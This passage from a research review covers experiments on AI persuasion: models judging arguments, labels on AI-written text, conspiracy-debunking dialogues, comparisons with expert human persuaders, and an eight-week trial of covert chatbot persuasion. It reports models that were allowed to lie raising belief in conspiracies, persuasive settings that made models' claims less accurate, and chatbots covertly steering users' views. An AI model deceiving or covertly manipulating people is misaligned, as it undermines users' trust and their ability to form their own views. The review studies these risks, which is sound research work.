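Here $p_o$ is the share of judgements that match the real outcome and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance. Half of the replies had earned deltas, so $p_e$ is 0.5. GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models, was right 58.9% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.589 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.178. GPT-4o-mini did worst, with about 54% correct and a kappa of 0.079.

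The models made different kinds of mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about three-quarters of the replies that had earned no delta, while GLM-4.7 rejected about 62% of the replies that had earned one. When the researchers told the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, all eight accepted fewer replies. Gemini went from accepting too many replies to rejecting too many, and its total number of errors hardly changed. A small change to the prompt can therefore alter how persuasive a set of arguments looks without making the model's judgments any more accurate.

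Longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models. But replies whose vocabulary differed from the post's persuaded people more often, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the post's wording. Confident language made replies more persuasive to people but had no reliable effect on models.

The study also found that emotional appeals worked less well on models than on people. Replies that relied on emotion alone succeeded 42% of the time with posters and 24% with models. This finding is less secure because it rests on about 60 replies, or 1% of the data. There is more evidence that appeals to credibility worked better on models than on people. The roughly 900 replies that combined logic, emotion and credibility succeeded 66% of the time with models and 57% with posters.

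Earlier work had similar results. Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, had five models score replies from 1 to 10, using pairs closely matched in topic. The models gave the higher score to the reply with the delta in 54% to 57% of pairs. When a model was given both replies together, it tended to choose the second one regardless of content. Having the models reason about specific persuasion strategies before scoring improved the results.

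These scores are low partly because deltas are such noisy labels that no judge could be right every time. Labruna and colleagues cite earlier research in which models identified winning arguments about as well as people did. The low scores may be due more to the difficulty any outsider has in predicting what will change a particular person's mind than to models being worse than human raters.

A system might write two drafts of an argument and keep the one that a judge model rates as more persuasive. If the judge is right 57% of the time, this is only seven percentage points better than choosing at random. Training a model to write arguments using these scores is riskier, because it will learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly. A judge that gives too much weight to credibility would probably reward an argument for citing an invented expert.

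Using several judges only partly solves this. The eight models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with the posters, so a panel would repeat many of the same errors. Before relying on a judge, developers should measure real readers' views before and after they read a sample of the texts, and check that the judge's scores predict the shifts.

### Telling readers that a machine wrote the text

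Most readers in the assault weapons ban experiment thought a person had written what they read. The effects might have been smaller if they had known AI had written it, which is one reason for proposals to label AI-written political messages.

Dönmez and Falenska describe a 2023 study by Elise Karinshak and colleagues in which people often rated AI-written vaccination messages as more persuasive than human-written ones, except when a label identified them as AI-written. These ratings don't show whether the messages changed readers' views.

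In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. Almost 95% of the readers who got a label believed it. The messages moved readers' own views by nearly 10 points on average, with no significant difference between the three groups.

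The two results are compatible. People may rate a text lower because a machine wrote it and still be influenced by its reasons. Labels can be worthwhile for honesty alone, but on this evidence they are weak protection against persuasion. Readers in the experiment were paid and saw the message whatever its label. On a news site or social network, a label might lead people to skip the text.

### How long the effect lasts

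Anthropic did not measure lasting effects, and Bai and colleagues asked readers for their opinion again in the same session in which they read the text. Neither study shows whether a shift of 3 points would last or disappear within hours.

Research on human writing gives some reason to expect part of the effect to last. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby (2018) randomly assigned people to read one of five opinion pieces. The articles moved readers' views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and an effect remained at least a month later. That result does not depend on who wrote the text, but newspaper columns are longer than most of the messages in the AI experiments and may carry more authority.

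To test whether the effect of model-written arguments lasts, researchers would have to survey both the people who read the arguments and those who read the control text again, because events in the meantime can change views in both groups. They would also need a larger sample, because some participants won't come back and a faded effect is harder to detect. If half of the effect fades, they would need about four times as many people to detect the rest with the same confidence.

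## Whether arguing in conversation changes views, in experiments and in ordinary use

The writer of a counter-argument has to guess why readers hold the view it attacks. One person may oppose nuclear power because of the waste and another because they remember an accident. In a conversation, each can state their reason, and the model can answer it. Experiments show that such conversations can change people's views substantially. But when a chatbot argued covertly during eight weeks of ordinary use, people's views hardly changed.

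### Answering the reasons a person gives

The clearest case of tailored rebuttal is an experiment on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. A model summarised the theory in a sentence, and each person rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds, responding to the evidence each person had given. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic.

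Belief in the conspiracy theory discussed fell by about 20%, which would take someone from 80 to 64. The effect was still there two months later, and belief in other conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered fell too. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and the rest as misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

The paper later needed a correction because the screening rules it described didn't match those used in the published analysis, as Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The authors said their findings held in a reanalysis, Retraction Watch reported in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data. The main analyses now include 2,044 people instead of the 2,190 first reported, and the reduction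 is still about 20%.

The same three researchers later tested which parts of the method produce the effect. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), they ran two new experiments with 2,193 people and changed one feature at a time. They told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. For others, they presented the exchange as a debate, told the model to inform instead of persuade, or roughly halved the length of its replies. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the model to persuade without facts or arguments.

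Most of these variations had about 130 participants each, enough to detect a halving of the effect but not a small drop. A larger comparison, with about 350 people in each group, replaced the dialogue with a single message from GPT-5.2 that answered the reasons the person had written down. The message was about as effective as the full conversation. This suggests that a single written counter-argument can achieve much of the effect of a conversation if the model is first told why the reader disagrees.

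However, the evidence is stronger for facts than for tailoring. Every factual version answered the participant's own reasons, so no group read good evidence without tailoring. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. In its experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election, tailored conversations reduced belief more than a bare statement that the claim was wrong. That statement lacked both evidence and tailoring, so either could explain the difference. Adapting the conversation to people's values instead of giving them information made no significant difference.

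This method can also spread false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

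### Whether the back-and-forth matters

Most political disagreements can't be settled by showing that a claim is false, so results on conspiracy theories may not carry over. Argyle and colleagues tested policy opinions in two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's position in one of four ways:

- a single generic message
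- a single message written for that person, using their traits and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which it gave arguments
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from counselling that draws out a person's own reasons to change.

All four methods shifted views by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and none clearly worked better than the others, though the researchers had expected each to work better than the one before it. People who moved towards their opponents' position usually did not become more willing to see those opponents as reasonable.

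A much larger study found a clear advantage for conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. A conversation with GPT-4o moved views 2.94 points (41%) further than a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52%).

These results may not conflict. The American experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more, so they could have missed a 41% improvement on a 3-point effect, which is 1.2 points. The British conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so people read far more than 200 words. Some of the advantage may come from the extra material rather than the chance to reply. Nobody in the British study read a message as long as a conversation, so its results don't separate the two.

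### More claims, and less accurate ones

Hackenburg and colleagues varied several other features. The table shows how many extra points each one added, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Change | Extra persuasion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with different post-training (March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.50 |
| Small and large Llama models choosing the reply that a trained scorer predicted would persuade most | 2.32 |
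| A prompt to give facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.43 |

Giving the model personal information had a small effect, even though one version included the participant's own explanation of their view. But people can explain their reasons during a conversation, so a model without this information could still tailor its replies. The small effect therefore casts more doubt on the value of targeting people by age or party than on the value of responding to what they say.

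Prompts that told the model to tell stories or appeal to moral values produced less persuasive replies than the prompt to give facts. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims, so this doesn't prove that adding a claim increases persuasion by that amount. A prompt to give facts may also change a reply's tone or structure.

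The most persuasive settings also produced more errors. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the facts prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The same prompt lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would shift views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. A conversation with those settings contained about 22 claims, nearly seven of them inaccurate. An average conversation contained fewer than six, about one of them inaccurate.

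The errors seem to be a side effect of making more claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Someone who wants an effective counter-argument therefore has no obvious reason to tolerate false evidence, but asking for more evidence makes checking it more important.

Similar conversations have also changed voters' candidate preferences. Simon describes a 2025 study of election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which people talked to a model that supported one of the leading candidates. The effect was larger than that of traditional video advertisements, and again much of the persuasion came from facts and evidence. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and also found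 that models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

### Against expert persuaders

If the amount of information matters so much, a model that writes quickly should have an advantage over any person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, published in June 2026, tested this in 18,978 conversations. In the three experiments on attitudes, British participants rated their agreement with a policy, exchanged typed messages with a person or a model, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or a model.

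The best human persuaders could win £1,000, and most of the expert groups had days or weeks to prepare. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies they expected to argue best. The table gives effects in points out of 100, compared with a chat about a non-political subject.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
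|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and seen what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their persuasiveness improved too little to distinguish from chance. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

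When the researchers limited the models to a debater's speed and length, the models lost their lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference was then 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way. Normally a model replied with 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Since speed and length changed together, the test can't show which mattered more.

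This link also helps explain why models and people did about equally well with single messages. In those experiments, both usually wrote texts of similar length, and readers couldn't tell how long the writing had taken. A model asked for a 200-word counter-argument loses most of the advantage it has in conversation.

Participants were bad at spotting false claims. How strongly they felt that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05), so a counter-argument still needs checking even when readers trust it.

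In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with a model or a professional fundraiser. The model raised the average donation by 21.3p over a control conversation, and the fundraisers, whose company had collected more than £800,000 for the charity, raised it by 6.6p. However, the amounts were small, and a model that can persuade people to donate can't necessarily persuade them to take other actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations had sizeable effects on political behaviour, but effects on attitudes and behaviour don't always go together.

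The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Much of a single conversation's effect seems to fade, although some of it can last for months.

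### People argue back less against an AI

In ordinary use, people usually know they are talking to a machine, which may change how they respond. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was an AI chatbot and others believed it was another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view.

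People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their views more. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less open to persuasion than people, so trying to change its mind seemed pointless. This was often because they thought AI had no real opinions or had fixed ones.

Because the same kind of model wrote both sets of replies, the belief about the partner must have caused the difference. Why the belief had this effect is less certain, since the researchers didn't control how much people argued. Some may have argued less because they were already persuaded. The topics were also mild, and someone with a strong view on abortion may argue with a chatbot as readily as with a person. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes similar results for political messages. People were more receptive to the opposing side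 when they thought an AI had written to them.

Tailored rebuttal works by answering a person's reasons, so the model has less to answer if people don't object. Costello and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people for their reasons before the conversation began, and a chatbot could do the same before it writes a counter-argument.

### Eight weeks of covert arguing

All these experiments presented people with an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead let people use a chatbot for two months, randomly assigning 3,160 participants to three groups. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

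Eight weeks of covert arguing shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, the shift was 1 percentage point for covert arguing and 21 for the open conversation. Users' stubbornness can't explain the gap, because the same kind of people shifted much more in the open conversation.

How often the subject came up is one possible explanation. The result for the covert group is an average over everyone in it, including people who never mentioned the policy:

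$$\text{average effect} = \text{share of people reached} \times \text{average effect on those reached}$$

An average shift of 0.034 could mean that one person in ten raised the subject and the chatbot moved each of them by 0.34, or that everyone raised it and the chatbot moved each person by only 0.034. Covert persuasion would be powerful in the first case, though opportunities for it are rare, and weak in the second even when the subject comes up.

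The number of claims probably differed too. A chatbot that has to hide its purpose can't fit 37 claims about tax policy into an answer about household bills. At the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found, three claims slipped into an answer would add about 1 point out of 100. That estimate applies their figure to a very different setting, but it suggests that a few remarks should have only a small effect.

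The open conversation probably worked better because it kept people on the subject, not because people were told its aim. In the conspiracy experiments, telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds had made no substantial difference. Timing explains less of the difference. The open conversation came after the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade. But if 40% of the covert effect had survived, as with GPT-4o after a month, the original shift would still have been only 0.085.

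A chatbot has less effect on people's views when nobody has told it to argue. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models told to argue a side had a large and statistically significant effect on people's answers. Models that simply gave information had no detectable effect, and the result was precise enough to rule out the smallest shift the researchers considered important.

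### Why the experiments may overstate the danger

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Campaigns face the same difficulty, as Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, because a voter has to receive a message before they can accept it. Simon reports that, once they included the cost of reaching people, they estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That is a useful saving, but persuading a voter still costs far more than generating the text, which is almost free.

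Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the American midterm elections of November 2026. CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that campaigns had begun to use AI in text messages, sometimes to persuade voters. In one campaign that Tadepalli cites, only 1.7% of the voters who got such messages replied. Even if every one of those conversations had produced the same 21-percentage-point shift as the open conversation in the field experiment, the shift across all the voters the campaign contacted would have been less than 0.4 points.

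Tadepalli also argues from the election results, in which polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races even though Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising. This is weak evidence about conversation, because advertisements don't answer anyone's objections and many other things could have caused the polling error. A shift of 0.4 points would also be undetectable given a polling error ten times as large.

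### Why it could still matter

A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have the campaigns' problem of attracting people, because they already use it. It could slant its answers the same way for every user at almost no extra cost. If covert arguing shifted 1% of people on an issue, a chatbot with 100 million users would shift a million of them. But an effect this small is hard to measure. If the three groups in the field experiment were about equal in size, each had only about 1,000 people, and the true effect could plausibly be close to zero or twice the estimate.

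The experiment also covered one economic policy, which may seldom come up when people ask for recipes or help with emails. Voters who ask a chatbot about a candidate, however, bring up the subject themselves. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes how campaigns are learning to influence the answers. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that supports new candidates, said candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. His team built a system to influence those answers, so he has an interest in saying so. But such influence would not require the chatbot's maker to give it persuasive instructions or the campaign to send a text message.

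Some people may also have many such conversations. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) notes reports of extremist groups using AI to scale up recruitment, where a recruiter needs to hold the attention of only a few people. A single conversation loses most of its effect within months, but repeated ones might maintain it or add to it. The expert comparison lists the effect of repeated conversations among the questions it has not yet tested.

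Some people seek out the open version by asking a chatbot for the best case against their own opinion. They will probably read the answer with some care, and may resemble the people who post on ChangeMyView more than the average voter. In the field experiment, the researchers arranged the open conversation, so its large effect shows what can happen when someone has one, but not how many people would ask for it.
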